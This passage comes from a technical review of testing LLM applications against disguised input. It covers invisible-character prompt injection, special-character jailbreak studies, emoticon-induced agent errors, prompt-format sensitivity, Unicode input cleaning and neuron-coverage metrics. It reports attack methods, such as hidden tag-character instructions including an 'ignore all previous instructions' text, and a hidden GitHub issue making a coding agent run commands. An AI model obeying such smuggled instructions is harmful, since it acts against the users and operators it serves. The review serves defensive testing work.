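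The model got one of four levels of help: no hint, a list of the code points involved, full decoding rules, or full rules plus a more aggressive hidden text that told the model to ignore all previous instructions. With a plain version of each question as a control, there were 30 × (2 × 4 + 1) = 270 test cases. Graves ran them on five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with and without a tool for running Python code, usually three times each, which produced 8,308 graded outputs. An output counted as compliance only if it contained the hidden answer and not the visible one.

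| Compliance (% of outputs) | No code tool | Code tool | Zero width code | Tag characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1 | 20.6 | 20.6 | 0.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8 | 49.2 | 27.5 | 22.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7 | 51.1 | 18.2 | 43.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9 | 71.2 | 41.5 | 55.0 |

The tool columns pool both encodings, and the encoding columns pool the tests with and without the tool. Each 0.1% is one output out of about 720. The tool makes such a difference because decoding takes only a few lines of code, and responses that used the tool to comply typically contained such code.

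These rates also depend heavily on the hints. When models received no hint, compliance was at most 1.1% without the tool and between 0 and 11% with it. The unhinted figures are more relevant to text hidden in a web page or an email, because whoever plants it usually can't add decoding rules to the operator's instructions. Graves reads the hinted results as a measure of what models can decode when prompted to.

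GPT-5.2 has the same figure, 20.6%, in two columns because nearly all of its compliance came from tests that combined the code tool with the zero width code. It also needed a hint. With all three present, it complied in 69 to 70% of cases when the hidden text was the milder one. The pairwise suites described in the previous section could miss this three-factor failure, because they only guarantee that the tool and the zero width code appear together at least once, possibly without a hint.

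Opus showed the opposite pattern. With the tool and a hint, it followed 100% of the milder instructions in tag characters but only 48 to 68% of those in the zero width code. Graves suggests that differences in the companies' tokenizers or training data explain this. One tokenizer may keep zero width characters as separate tokens and merge tag characters into longer ones, while another does the reverse. Merged characters would be harder for a model to decode. Graves did not test this explanation. A filter that removes tag characters before the model receives them could also explain the OpenAI models' near-zero rates on those characters, and an outside tester could not easily tell which explanation is right.

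A test suite built on one model can miss serious weaknesses in another. A team that developed its tests on GPT-5.2 and kept only those that produced failures would keep the zero-width code and drop tag characters as harmless. If the team then switched to Opus, its suite would lack tag characters, the encoding Opus followed most often.

The aggressive wording seemed to lower compliance for Opus (from 32.0% to 23.9%) and GPT-5.2 (from 11.8% to 6.1%) and to raise it for Sonnet (from 43.7% to 59.6%). However, the comparison is uneven because the aggressive text always came with full decoding rules, while the figures for the milder text appear to average three levels of help, including tests without hints, which rarely worked. Sonnet's increase may therefore come from the extra help. For GPT-5.2, a fair comparison would show a larger drop. If nearly all of its compliance came from zero width tests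 with the tool, an overall 6.1% corresponds to about 24% in those tests, against about 70% with the milder text.

### Safety failures by type of disguise

The hidden instructions in that experiment were harmless, but *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Models* (Sarabamoun, 2025) tested disguised requests that a model should refuse. The study altered ten base prompts, on subjects such as hate speech and privacy violations, in 15 ways and made over 2,800 attempts on seven open-weight models. The alterations fall into four families: control characters (including invisible ones), homoglyphs, changes to word structure (such as reordered letters and odd spaces), and encodings such as Base64 and hexadecimal.

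| Attack success rate (% of attempts) | Control characters | Homoglyphs | Structure | Encodings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 3.8B | 52 | 42 | 44 | 94 | 58.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 76 | 92 | 84 | 90 | 85.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 84 | 80 | 70 | 78 | 78.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 28 | 26 | 66 | 40 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 82 | 86 | 86 | 60 | 78.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 56 | 56 | 72 | 72 | 64.0 |
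| gpt-oss 20B | 4 | 10 | 32 | 28 | 18.5 |
| Mean of the seven | 54.6 | 56.0 | 64.9 | 66.0 | 60.4 |

Sarabamoun calls encodings the most effective family, but they beat structural changes by only about one point in these results. The differences between models are much larger, and size does not explain them. The 8B version of DeepSeek-R1 failed about half as often as the 7B and 14B versions.

The study gives no failure rate for the same requests in plain text, so it can't show how many failures the disguise caused. Mistral 7B might have complied with many of the requests without the disguise. The narrow confidence intervals (82.1 to 88.9% for Mistral) probably understate the uncertainty, because hundreds of variants of ten prompts are less informative than hundreds of different prompts. In some DeepSeek responses, the reasoning text partly complied with the request but the final answer looked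 safe, so the failure count depends on which text the test oracle evaluates.

Sarabamoun also measured how far failures transferred between models. The average correlation between two models' results was 0.43, which when squared means that one model's results account for about 18% of the variation in another's. The correlation was 0.72 for encodings (about 52% of the variation) and 0.28 for structural changes (about 8%). A team could use one open model to roughly predict which encodings will make another fail, but this would be nearly useless for reordered letters.

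An older study shows how accuracy and safety can pull in opposite directions. *Impact of Non-Standard Unicode Characters on Security and Comprehension* (2024) tried 38 character sets on 15 models and sorted the results into safety failures, hallucinations and comprehension errors. Its counts for some of the models are:

| Character sets out of 38 | Safety failures | Hallucinations | Comprehension errors |
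|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 1 | 16 | 21 |
| Llama 2 70B | 1 | 6 | 31 |
| Llama 3 70B | 11 | 25 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 30 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 35 | 2 | 1 |

Llama 2 had far fewer safety failures than Claude 3 Opus here, mostly because it failed to understand the text, so a tester who counted only safety failures would have recommended the wrong model for understanding the input. The three counts add up to 38 for every model, so either no model ever refused correctly or the scoring had no category for correct refusals. All 15 models are now old, and the pattern matters more than the exact numbers. A company that upgrades to a model that understands text better should rerun its safety tests on disguised text, even if the old model passed them all.

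### Stylized letters and emoticons

People on social media write in script, gothic or double-struck letters, which are separate Unicode characters that imitate typefaces and are still readable to humans. In *TinyAttack*, Mamta, Grecu and Cocarascu (2026) converted ordinary text into five such styles and gave it to models for language-processing tasks. Performance dropped by 29 to 92% on open models (Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen) and by 6 to 88.5% on closed ones (Gemini and GPT), depending on the model and task.

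Emoticons consist of ordinary punctuation and letters, which also have meanings in program code. *False Friends in the Shell* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked an agent to delete a temporary directory and ended the request with a tilde to sound relaxed. A tilde stands for the user's home directory in many command-line systems, and the agent deleted the home directory instead.

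The researchers started from about 62,000 emoticons from online forums and kept 20,522 that share symbols with four programming languages. They had a model write 3,757 test conversations, each ending in an emoticon, on 21 kinds of coding task. Six models answered each conversation five times, for 112,710 responses. On average, 38.6% of the responses did something other than what the user had asked for, and the rate ranged from 34.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 43.8% for GLM-4.6.

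More than 90% of these wrong responses were valid code, so a syntax check would not have caught them. Another model judged that 52.0% of the valid ones would do harm beyond leaving the task unfinished, for example by deleting the wrong files.

These rates are much higher than a typical developer would see, because Jiang and colleagues favored emoticons that look like code and tasks in which a mistake would be destructive. Their measure also counts any response that doesn't match the intended command, so it may include ordinary coding mistakes. In their survey of 60 developers, 14 had used emoticons with coding assistants, two of them daily.

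They conclude that confusion is rarer with more context, because single messages made up 43.2 to 49.1% of cases, while conversations that had already used the symbol in its technical sense made up 22.4 to 26.2%. But each model's figures for the three types of context add up to about 100%, so they look like shares of the confused cases. They support the conclusion only if the dataset has similar numbers of each type.

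Of 105 prompts that had confused GPT-4.1-mini, 76.2% still caused wrong or unsafe behavior in an agent built with the LangChain framework and 67.6% in one built with CAMEL. The agents may not be the reason the other prompts passed, since some prompts that fail once will pass on a second try with the same model. On a sample of 210 prompts, adding a system prompt about emoticons lowered Gemini's failure rate from 39.1% to 35.2% but raised GLM's from 49.0% to 52.6%. Claude and Qwen did best in the main test, apparently because they more often asked the user what the symbol meant.

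### Harmless changes of layout

Most people who write prompts don't think about whether to put a colon or a dash after "Question". Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, built a tool called FormatSpread to measure how much such choices matter. It begins with a grammar that defines which formats are equivalent. The basic unit is a field, which consists of a descriptor $d$ (such as "Passage"), a separator $s$ (such as a colon and a space) and a slot for the text:

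$$B_1(d, s, f) = f(d)\, s\, \langle \text{text} \rangle .$$

The function $f$ can change only the descriptor's case, for example to "PASSAGE". Other rules join fields with a chosen spacing and number the options in a list, as in "(A)" or "[I]". Two formats are equivalent if the same rules produce them from the same descriptors. Equivalent formats can therefore differ in case, punctuation, spacing and numbering, but not in wording. Additional restrictions exclude combinations that nobody would write.

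For equivalent formats $p_1, \dots, p_n$, a dataset $D$ and a measure $m$ such as accuracy, the spread is the gap between the best format and the worst:

$$\text{spread} = \max_i m(p_i, D) - \min_i m(p_i, D).$$

With 320 formats and 1,000 examples, measuring this directly would take 320,000 model calls for each task. FormatSpread works with a fixed budget instead, half for finding the best format and half for finding the worst. It uses Thompson sampling, a method for dividing a limited number of trials among options of unknown quality. For each format $i$, the program keeps the number of examples tried, $N_i$, and the number answered correctly, $S_i$. Before each small batch of examples it draws a plausible accuracy for every format,

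$$\theta_i \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha_i + S_i,\; \beta_i + N_i - S_i),$$

where $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ express what it assumed at the start. It then runs the batch on the format with the highest draw, or the lowest when it is looking for the worst format. A format with few results gives widely scattered draws, so it still gets a chance, while one with many mediocre results soon drops out. With 51,200 calls, the estimated spread was within one accuracy point of the true one. Dividing the same budget equally among the formats left an error of four points.

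Sclar and colleagues ran this search on 53 tasks, mostly with one worked example in the prompt. The median spread was 6.4 points for GPT-3.5, with a maximum of 56.2, and 17.1 points for LLaMA-2-70B, with a maximum of 87.6. The figures are not strictly comparable, because OpenAI's interface did not expose all the probabilities and the two models had to be scored differently. The spread grows as the search includes more formats. Going from 10 formats to 20 would raise it by at least five points for about 17% of tasks.

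They also checked whether similar formats give similar results. They took chains of three formats, each differing from the one before by a single change, and measured how often accuracy rose at both steps or fell at both steps. Random ordering would produce this in a third of cases, since two of the six possible orders consistently rise or fall. The measured shares were 32.4% and 33.6%, so knowing the accuracy of two neighboring formats is almost no help in predicting the next one's. In one task, removing the colons after two descriptors raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%.

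These models are history, and the scoring may have exaggerated their sensitivity. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models the same questions in 12 templates that varied the wording as well as the layout. A common way to score multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities that the model gives to the listed options. With that method, Gemma-2 scored between 25% and 90% on a science test, depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another model read the full answers and judged whether they were right, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. For GPT-4.1-mini, scored in the same way, it was also about 0.5 points. (The paper also gives Gemma-2 a range of 17 points under the judge, which can't be right, because twelve scores with that standard deviation can't be more than about 2.5 points apart.)

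Hua and colleagues conclude that the templates made little difference to whether answers were correct. Their conclusion is convincing for average scores but less so for single questions. In a check by human graders, only 73% of the questions got the same verdict under all 12 templates. For GPT-4.1-mini on competition mathematics, the share was 68%. The models always chose their most likely token, so random sampling can explain little of this variation. Some questions went from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, and the average barely moved. A customer of the shop asks one question in one layout, so an average could hide a failure that the customer would notice.

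The strict scoring that Hua and colleagues criticize is appropriate when the product itself depends on the answer's format. If the shop's software looks for a product code in a fixed place in the answer, a correct answer in an unexpected form still causes an error, so the test should count it as a failure.

The newest model in their test dates from April 2025. Size and training give some reason to expect later models to do better, but the evidence is mixed. *PromptResponse* (2026) cites a comparison of plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML in which the format affected GPT-4 less than GPT-3.5 and no format was always best. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites another comparison, in which the standard deviation across prompts was slightly higher for the 70B version of Llama 2's chat model (0.156) than for the 7B version (0.133).

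Nearly all of this work measures accuracy. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that safety studies also try several reasonable formats before treating a score as independent of format. The model behind an input filter may also be sensitive to format. *Vulnerability of LLMs to Vertically Aligned Text Manipulations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that writing words from top to bottom, which people read easily, can substantially lower models' accuracy in text classification, a task that includes detecting harmful content.

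### Which inputs behave alike?

Inputs within some of the classes a tester might choose have fairly similar effects. Different ways of splitting the same clean text into tokens gave similar accuracy in large models. In the 2024 Unicode study, eight stylized alphabets, including gothic, double-struck and several bold ones, each caused safety failures in seven to nine of the 15 models. The number of character sets that caused a safety failure ranged from 1 to 35 across models, so a tester with a limited budget would probably learn more by testing a second model than by testing a second alphabet.

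Even these classes depend on the model. With one character per token, Qwen3-32B's accuracy on clean text fell only from 95.6% to 93.0%, but the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B's fell from 58.9% to 24.0%. The effect of layout also depends on the model. *On the Brittleness of LLMs* (2025) tested seven models on simple questions about whether a set contains a given item. Only a few templates led to correct answers on every query in all seven models, and many did so in only one or two.

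"Text with invisible characters" is too broad to be one test class, since the result depends on how many there are, how varied they are, how long the text is and whether they carry a message. It is also too narrow, because visible characters can cause failures too. When Zhuo and colleagues replaced the invisible selectors with a capital A, accuracy fell to 3.2% with one A per character, lower than with two. The tokenizer had merged many of the A's with the letters next to them, and the anomaly disappeared when they forced each character into its own token. Whether an added character merges with its neighbors can therefore affect a model more than whether a person can see it. A test suite would do better to group changes by whether they remove letters, add noise or carry a message, and to vary the amount of change and the length of the text within each group.

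Testing a few characters from a class, such as punctuation, may not show how a model handles the rest. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports accuracy for 30 choices of one character in the prompt. For one combination of model and benchmark, accuracy was between 79.0% and 81.4% with 29 of the characters, but 65.0% with the question mark. The question mark was among the best choices in a second combination and the worst in a third, where accuracy was 35.0% with the question mark and 74.9% with the exclamation mark.

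A tester who picked five of the 30 characters at random would have a 5/30, or about 17%, chance of including the one bad character. For at least a 95% chance, the tester would need to pick 29, so it is easier to test all 30.

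## Does cleaning the input reduce what must be tested?

Cleaning can turn many different inputs into one before the rest of the product reads them. Write $c$ for the cleaning program. If two messages $x$ and $x'$ have the same cleaned form, every answer $y$ is equally likely for both:

$$c(x) = c(x') \;\Rightarrow\; P(y \mid c(x)) = P(y \mid c(x')).$$

Testers usually have to assume that inputs in the same class will produce the same behavior. When cleaning turns different inputs into the same text, the model receives identical tokens, so only random sampling can make its answers differ.

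Cleaning the input can greatly reduce the number of inputs to test. Suppose each of the five places before, between and after the letters of "lamp" holds either nothing or one of the 256 variation selectors. That gives 257⁵, or about 1.1 trillion, versions of the word. A program that deletes variation selectors turns all of them into "lamp", so tests of the plain word cover them too. Deleting the selectors would also undo the loss of accuracy they caused on the mathematics problems, because the model would receive the original text.

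Cleaning the input reduces what must be tested only if every later part of the product reads the cleaned text and messages with the same cleaned form need the same answer. Some kinds of cleaning give the same form to messages that need different answers.

### Invalid bytes

The simplest way to handle a message that is not valid UTF-8 is to reject it with an error. All such messages then get the same response, and the model never receives them. Deleting only the bad bytes is riskier, because it joins the text on either side.

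A similar problem affects Java, which stores text in UTF-16 and uses a pair of surrogates for each tag character. *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), examines a commonly proposed Java function for deleting tag characters. The function can leave two unpaired surrogates side by side, and these form a new tag character. AWS's replacement also deletes unpaired surrogates and repeats the process until the text stops changing. A product that rejected unpaired surrogates at the start would not have this problem.

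### Normalization

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent sequences represent the same character and should look and behave the same. For example, "é" can be one code point or an "e" followed by a combining accent. NFC, the usual canonical form, splits such characters into their parts, sorts the accents into a fixed order and recombines them where possible. "Crème brûlée" has three accented letters, so it can be written in 2³ = 8 canonically equivalent ways, which NFC reduces to one. NFC is low-risk, and the web standards body W3C recommends it for all web content.

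Compatibility equivalence is looser and includes characters that may look different, such as full-width letters, superscripts and fractions. The NFKC form also removes these differences.

| Input | After NFC | After NFKC |
|---|---|---|
| "e" and a combining accent | é | é |
| ｌａｍｐ (full-width letters) | unchanged | lamp |
| lаmp (with a Cyrillic "а") | unchanged | unchanged |
| "lamp" with a zero width space | unchanged | unchanged |
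| 5² | unchanged | 52 |
| 1¼ | unchanged | 11⁄4 |

NFKC leaves the Cyrillic letter unchanged because Unicode treats it as a different letter from the Latin "a", even though the two look alike. It does convert gothic, double-struck and other stylized letters, so testers would not have to try each of those alphabets separately.

The last two rows show that cleaning can change the meaning of a question. "What is 5²?" would reach the model as "What is 52?", and a request for 1¼ meters of cable would appear to be for eleven quarters of a meter. The Unicode Consortium warns that the compatibility forms "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". A shop could convert only full-width letters and digits, whose width probably adds little meaning to its customers' questions.

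### Invisible characters

Neither form removes invisible characters in general. trackr.live's *Invisible Unicode Tags Smuggle Instructions Past Your LLM Filter* reports that NFKC leaves tag characters in place, so a product has to delete them by their code point range. Deleting every character that software normally hides would also remove some that are part of ordinary writing.

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) gives the example of a Persian word that means "a letter" with a zero width non-joiner and "names of" without it. The Sinhala name of Sri Lanka needs a zero width joiner to look right. Graves points out that many emoji also use joiners. Tag characters form the flags of England, Scotland and Wales, which turn into plain black flags when a program deletes the tags. AWS accepts this loss because it affects few flags and rarely matters to a business.

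A more careful rule would keep joiners only where they belong. For identifiers such as usernames, the Unicode Consortium specifies the contexts in which a program may allow them, for instance between two Arabic letters that would otherwise connect. Applied to chat messages, this rule would delete every joiner from an English sentence and keep the one in the Persian word. It would also break emoji, because the permitted contexts all involve letters, and the shop would have to add an exception. Some ambiguity would remain even then, because Tamil needs a joiner in only one case, but the general rule allows many other Tamil sequences in which the joiner makes no visible difference.

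The product can also reject messages with suspicious characters, or deliver them and raise an alert. In each case, trackr.live recommends counting these characters in the raw request. Application logs often contain only the cleaned prompt, so without that count the shop could not tell whether anyone was sending hidden text.

### Look-alikes

To compare strings by appearance, the Unicode Consortium defines a "skeleton". For left-to-right text, a program computes it in four steps:

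1. Split characters into their canonical parts.
2. Delete the characters that software normally hides.
3. Replace each remaining character with its prototype from a table of look-alikes.
4. Split the result into canonical parts again.

Text with right-to-left letters first needs its characters put in display order. Two strings count as confusable if their skeletons are equal.

In the altered "lamp", the zero width space disappears and the Cyrillic letter becomes a Latin "a". The "m" becomes "rn", because the table also treats these as look-alikes. The plain word has the same skeleton, "larnp", so a filter that compares skeletons would match the two. But the full question becomes "ls the larnp in stock?". The Consortium says skeletons are not for display, and they would also be a poor input for the model. Look-alike matching therefore reduces the tests a word filter needs, but not the tests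 the model needs.

It also produces false matches. The Russian word for litter, "сор", has the same skeleton as the English "cop", and the product codes A1 and Al also share a skeleton. The Unicode Consortium expects its checks for look-alikes in other scripts to flag many legitimate strings. The developer of one identifier-checking library, quoted on the blog paultendo, calls the default table "extremely buggy" and counts at least 19 exceptions it needs for ASCII and Greek.

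Another approach is to replace look-alikes only in words that mix scripts. To find these words, a program lists the scripts that use each character and checks whether any script appears in every list. For the altered "lamp", none does, because no script contains both the Latin letters and the Cyrillic one. The program would then replace the Cyrillic letter, and the model would receive "lamp". However, the Consortium's example "ѕсоре", which looks like "scope" but is entirely Cyrillic, would pass unchanged. A Russian customer who asked for a "USB-кабель" (a USB cable) might also have some letters replaced unnecessarily.

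### The order of filtering and cleaning

Suppose a filter looks for a forbidden word, and a message contains that word with a zero width space in the middle. If the filter runs before the cleaner, it finds no match. The cleaner then deletes the space, and the model receives the forbidden word intact. This is arguably worse than not cleaning, because the model might have had trouble reading the damaged word. The opposite mistake is to check a cleaned copy but send the model the original. A product avoids both mistakes by making one cleaned version and using it everywhere.

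The order of steps within the cleaner also matters. If an invisible character separates an "e" from its accent, a cleaner that normalizes before deleting invisible characters leaves the two parts uncombined. Normalizing again fixes this. NFKC changes "ſold", written with the old long "s", to "sold", but the look-alike table changes it to "fold", so the result depends on which runs first.

According to the Unicode Consortium, joining two normalized strings can also produce an unnormalized one, for example if the second begins with an accent. The chat template joins texts in every message, so it can undo normalization this way. A check for the template's own markers also has to come after NFKC, because NFKC turns full-width punctuation into the ordinary punctuation that some markers contain.

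The model also receives text from sources other than customers' messages. In an example from AWS, an assistant summarizes an email that contains an invisible instruction to delete the whole inbox. A cleaner that runs only on chat box input would not process that email.

### Meaning in ordinary characters

No Unicode normalization form changes ASCII text, and many encodings produce only ASCII. In Base64, for example, "lamp" becomes "bGFtcA==". A cleaner could try to decode such strings, but it would also decode some product codes by mistake. Encodings can also be nested. Four encodings in up to three layers give 4 + 4² + 4³ = 84 possible sequences, and a sender can apply them to any part of a message.

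For these reasons, AWS's *Protect your generative AI applications against encoding-based attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* recommends letting encoded input through and checking the model's answer instead. Guardrails is AWS's filtering service for AI products. A user might ask for an encoded answer to get past this check, so AWS adds a filter for such requests. Customers who want stricter protection can block encoded text altogether. The post claims that checking the output works regardless of how the input was encoded, but gives no measured detection rates. Checking the answer's text can't catch every harmful action. In AWS's own email example, the model could empty the inbox and still return a good summary.

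Layout is also hard to clean. Removing extra spaces and line breaks would undo some unusual arrangements, but it would also ruin tables and Python code, where indentation is part of the program. A coding assistant's cleaner cannot simply delete the tilde from an emoticon either, because in another message the tilde may mean the home directory.

### How vendors handle invisible characters

AWS leaves the cleaning to its customers. It publishes code that deletes tag characters before the text reaches the model, and suggests Guardrails as an alternative. With Guardrails, the developer describes the unwanted characters as a "denied topic" and adds sample phrases. The service then blocks matching messages instead of cleaning them, so AWS advises developers to check for false positives on their expected traffic.

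In 2025, Google declined to act on a report from FireTail, a security company, about tag characters in Gemini. According to BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*, FireTail tested several assistants and found that Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok were vulnerable, while ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted. FireTail said Google had replied that the attack "can only result in social engineering", meaning tricking a person, and that a fix would not make users less prone to such attacks.

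Google's argument is reasonable for text that users paste into a chat themselves. It is weaker for the emails and calendar invitations that Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) describes, because a user who asks for a summary cannot see the hidden text. It is weaker still for agents. Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* describes how hidden text in a GitHub issue could make Jules, Google's coding agent, run arbitrary commands. According to this security blog, Google had known of the weakness for over a year without fixing it in the model or its programming interface (API), so every product built on Gemini inherited it.

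The findings on Claude conflict. It resisted invisible instructions in FireTail's test, but Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* names it as a model that supports them, and Graves found that three Claude models often followed them when given a code tool and a hint. Perhaps FireTail tested a chat product that cleans its input, while the others used the model through the API. Sourcegraph fixed the problem within Amp, its coding agent, and Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits* reports that a few vendors have made fixes at the API level. The shop therefore has to test the exact model and interface it uses, and retest after updates.

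A fix for tag characters also does not remove other hidden text. FireTail's *Peek-A-Boo! 🫣 Emoji Smuggling and Modern LLMs* (2026) describes text hidden inside an emoji, and trackr.live notes that a rule for tag characters misses text encoded in variation selectors.

### Testing the cleaner

The cleaner is ordinary code that always gives the same output for the same input, so conventional testing works well on it. Testers can run each of the 1,112,064 valid code points through it. They could even test all 1.2 trillion ordered pairs, which would take one machine about 14 days at a million strings per second.

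Testing each code point on its own would reveal a bug in the Java code that AWS recommends. To decide whether a code point is a surrogate, the code checks only its last four hexadecimal digits. U+2D800, a rare Chinese character, is therefore mistaken for the surrogate U+D800 and deleted. The same happens to 2,047 other rare Chinese characters and to all the characters of Sutton SignWriting, a script for sign languages. The older function that AWS criticizes wrongly keeps U+E0000 and U+E007F, the code points at the two ends of the tag block. A boundary test would catch this second bug, which AWS corrects without mentioning it.

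For normalization, the Unicode Consortium supplies a file of conformance tests. A useful check on the whole cleaner is to run it twice and compare the results:

$$c(c(x)) = c(x).$$

The cleaner that left the "e" and its accent uncombined would fail this check. Testers also need a collection of legitimate text that should keep its meaning after cleaning, including Persian and Sinhala words, regional flags, superscripts and product codes. They can check that the model receives the cleaned text by sending a marked message by each route (the chat box, an email, a retrieved document) and logging the code points that arrive.

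Some of these tests need repeating when a new version of Unicode comes out. The Unicode Consortium guarantees that normalization will not change for characters that both versions contain, but an older cleaner may fail to normalize newly added characters. Skeletons can change between versions, so a filter that stores them has to recompute them.

Even a perfect cleaner leaves most of the input space unchanged. ASCII has 95 printable characters, including the space, so there are 95²¹, or about 3 × 10⁴¹, strings as long as the plain lamp question. Normalization changes none of these strings, which include typing errors, emoticons, encodings in ordinary letters and under-trained tokens made of plain letters.

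## Can coverage be measured inside the model?

Cleaning leaves far too many inputs to test one by one, but testers of ordinary software can measure progress by how much of the program their tests have run. Line coverage is the share of the program's lines that ran in at least one test. Branch coverage is the share of branches that at least one test took, where a branch is either of the two paths the program can follow at a decision point.

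Suppose the shop's software sets the delivery fee to €5, then changes it to zero if the order exceeds €50. A test with a €60 order runs every line but takes only one of the two branches, so line coverage is 100% and branch coverage is 50%. Adding a test with a €40 order raises branch coverage to 100%. If the shop promised free delivery from €50 upward, the program is wrong for orders of exactly €50, and neither test shows it. Low coverage is therefore more informative than high coverage, because a test can't expose a mistake in a line it never runs, but it can run the faulty line and still miss the mistake.

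A single question can run nearly all of a language model's code, so line coverage is high almost immediately. The code is mostly a loop that multiplies and adds numbers, and it runs the same lines for a question about lamps as for a request for a poem. A longer message repeats the loop more times, and a few branches depend on the text, such as the one that ends the answer at a stop marker. The numbers do differ between inputs, so researchers have tried to measure coverage there.

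### Neurons instead of lines

A neuron is a unit in the network that computes one number, its activation, from the numbers before it. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, trace neuron coverage to DeepXplore, a testing system from 2017. If $N$ is the set of neurons, $a_n(x)$ is the activation of neuron $n$ on input $x$ and $T$ is a threshold, a test suite $S$ has the coverage

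$$\text{NC}(S) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \max_{x \in S} a_n(x) > T\}|}{|N|}.$$

A toy network with four neurons and two input numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, shows how this works:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | max(0, x₁ − x₂) | max(0, x₂ − x₁) | max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) | max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂) |
| Range in training | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 |
| Test A: (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
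| Test B: (1, 3) | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The coverage of these two tests depends on the criterion:

| What the criterion counts | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Neurons with an activation above 0.5 | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Neurons with an activation above 2.5 | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Halves of each neuron's training range that a test reached | 5 of 8 (62.5%) |
| Neurons that went above their training range | 1 of 4 (25%) |
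| Neurons that were the most active one in some test | 2 of 4 (50%) |

A third test, (0, 0), activates neuron 4 and brings the first figure to 100%. None of these calculations uses the network's answers, so coverage would be the same if all three answers were wrong.

Two newer criteria measure relationships between neurons. NLC measures how activations within a layer vary together, and causality-aware coverage counts the links between neurons that the tests reveal.

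Each neuron in a language model has a separate activation for every token, so applying any of this also requires choosing how to handle those values. Ren and colleagues average over all the tokens in the input. This makes the calculation manageable but could hide unusual text. If one strange token among 100 gives a neuron an activation of 10 and the others give it 0, the average is only 0.1.

### What neuron coverage tracks

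Ren and colleagues tested seven criteria on models from 2018 to 2023 with 12 million to 7 billion parameters. In their first test, they measured coverage on 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly, then added 5,000 slightly altered copies that the model got wrong. On Llama 2, coverage outside the training range rose from 45.0% to as much as 67.5%.

But copies with similar alterations that the model still answered correctly raised this kind of coverage almost as much. In decoder-only models, the design behind most chatbots, the average increase was 22.1 percentage points for copies the model got wrong and 21.6 for those it got right. Across all criteria and models, the paper gives the average difference as 0.28 points in one place and 0.32 in another, and the figures in its table work out to 0.23. Nearly all of the gain came from adding new text, whether or not the model failed on it.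 Neuron coverage did best in its simple version with a threshold of 0.75, where errors added 4.1 points in decoder-only models and harmless changes added 1.9. Oddly for a coverage measure, NLC usually fell when the researchers added errors, because near-copies can reduce the variation in a suite.

The criteria were better at distinguishing a varied suite from a repetitive one. Ren and colleagues altered a small sample of the 5,000 original texts to build two more suites, one of the same size as the original and one larger. The original should have the highest coverage and the smaller altered suite the lowest. This order held in 26 of 33 combinations of model and criterion for classification, and in 18 of 22 for translation and summarization. (The paper's total is 44 out of 56, but its tables contain 55 cases.) Several of the failures came from low thresholds, at which even a repetitive suite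 activated almost every neuron. If most of the shop's 5,000 test messages were rewordings of the lamp question, a well-chosen criterion would probably reveal the repetition.

The paper uses "fairness" to mean balance between answer categories. A suite of 2,500 texts from each of two categories should score higher than 5,000 texts from one category, which should score higher than 2,500 from one category. The scores followed this order in 30 of 33 cases.

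Finally, the researchers used coverage to guide fuzzing. Starting from 1,000 texts, a program replaced words with synonyms, changed tenses or repeated words. It kept an altered text for further changes if that text raised coverage. Each method produced 10,000 texts.

| Guidance | Texts that the model got wrong |
|---|---|
| None (random changes) | 1,589 |
| Activation above a threshold | 1,604 |
| Activation outside the training range | 1,815 |
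| Activation above the training range | 1,801 |
| All three | 2,045 |

The first criterion's 15 extra errors could easily be due to chance. All three criteria together found 29% more errors than random fuzzing, which is a useful gain, but measuring coverage took about 265 seconds. Random fuzzing would need roughly 2,900 more texts to find as many errors. The paper doesn't report how long those texts would take, so random fuzzing might find as many errors in the same computing time.

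### Looking only at safety

Most neurons have little to do with whether a model refuses a harmful request. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, therefore measure coverage along a small number of directions in the model's hidden states, the vectors that it passes from layer to layer. They find the directions and measure coverage in four steps:

1. They give the model 100 harmful prompts, balanced across categories of harm, and record its hidden states in four middle layers.
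2. They subtract the average hidden state, $\mu_0$, and use principal component analysis to find the 64 directions along which the prompts differ most.
3. They compute how far each test prompt $x$ lies along each direction $v_j$, where $h(x)$ is the prompt's hidden state:

$$f_j(x) = v_j^{\top}(h(x) - \mu_0).$$

4. They turn these values into six criteria.

Three of the criteria treat the directions separately. They measure the share of directions on which some prompt scores above 5, the share that are among the top two for some prompt, and the share of ten intensity bands that the prompts reach on each direction. The other three concern combinations of directions. One counts how many of the 2,016 pairs among the 64 directions have a single prompt that scores above 2.5 on both. The last two sort the calibration prompts into 32 clusters. One counts the clusters that the test suite reaches,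 and the other counts the clusters that have a test prompt unusually far from their center.

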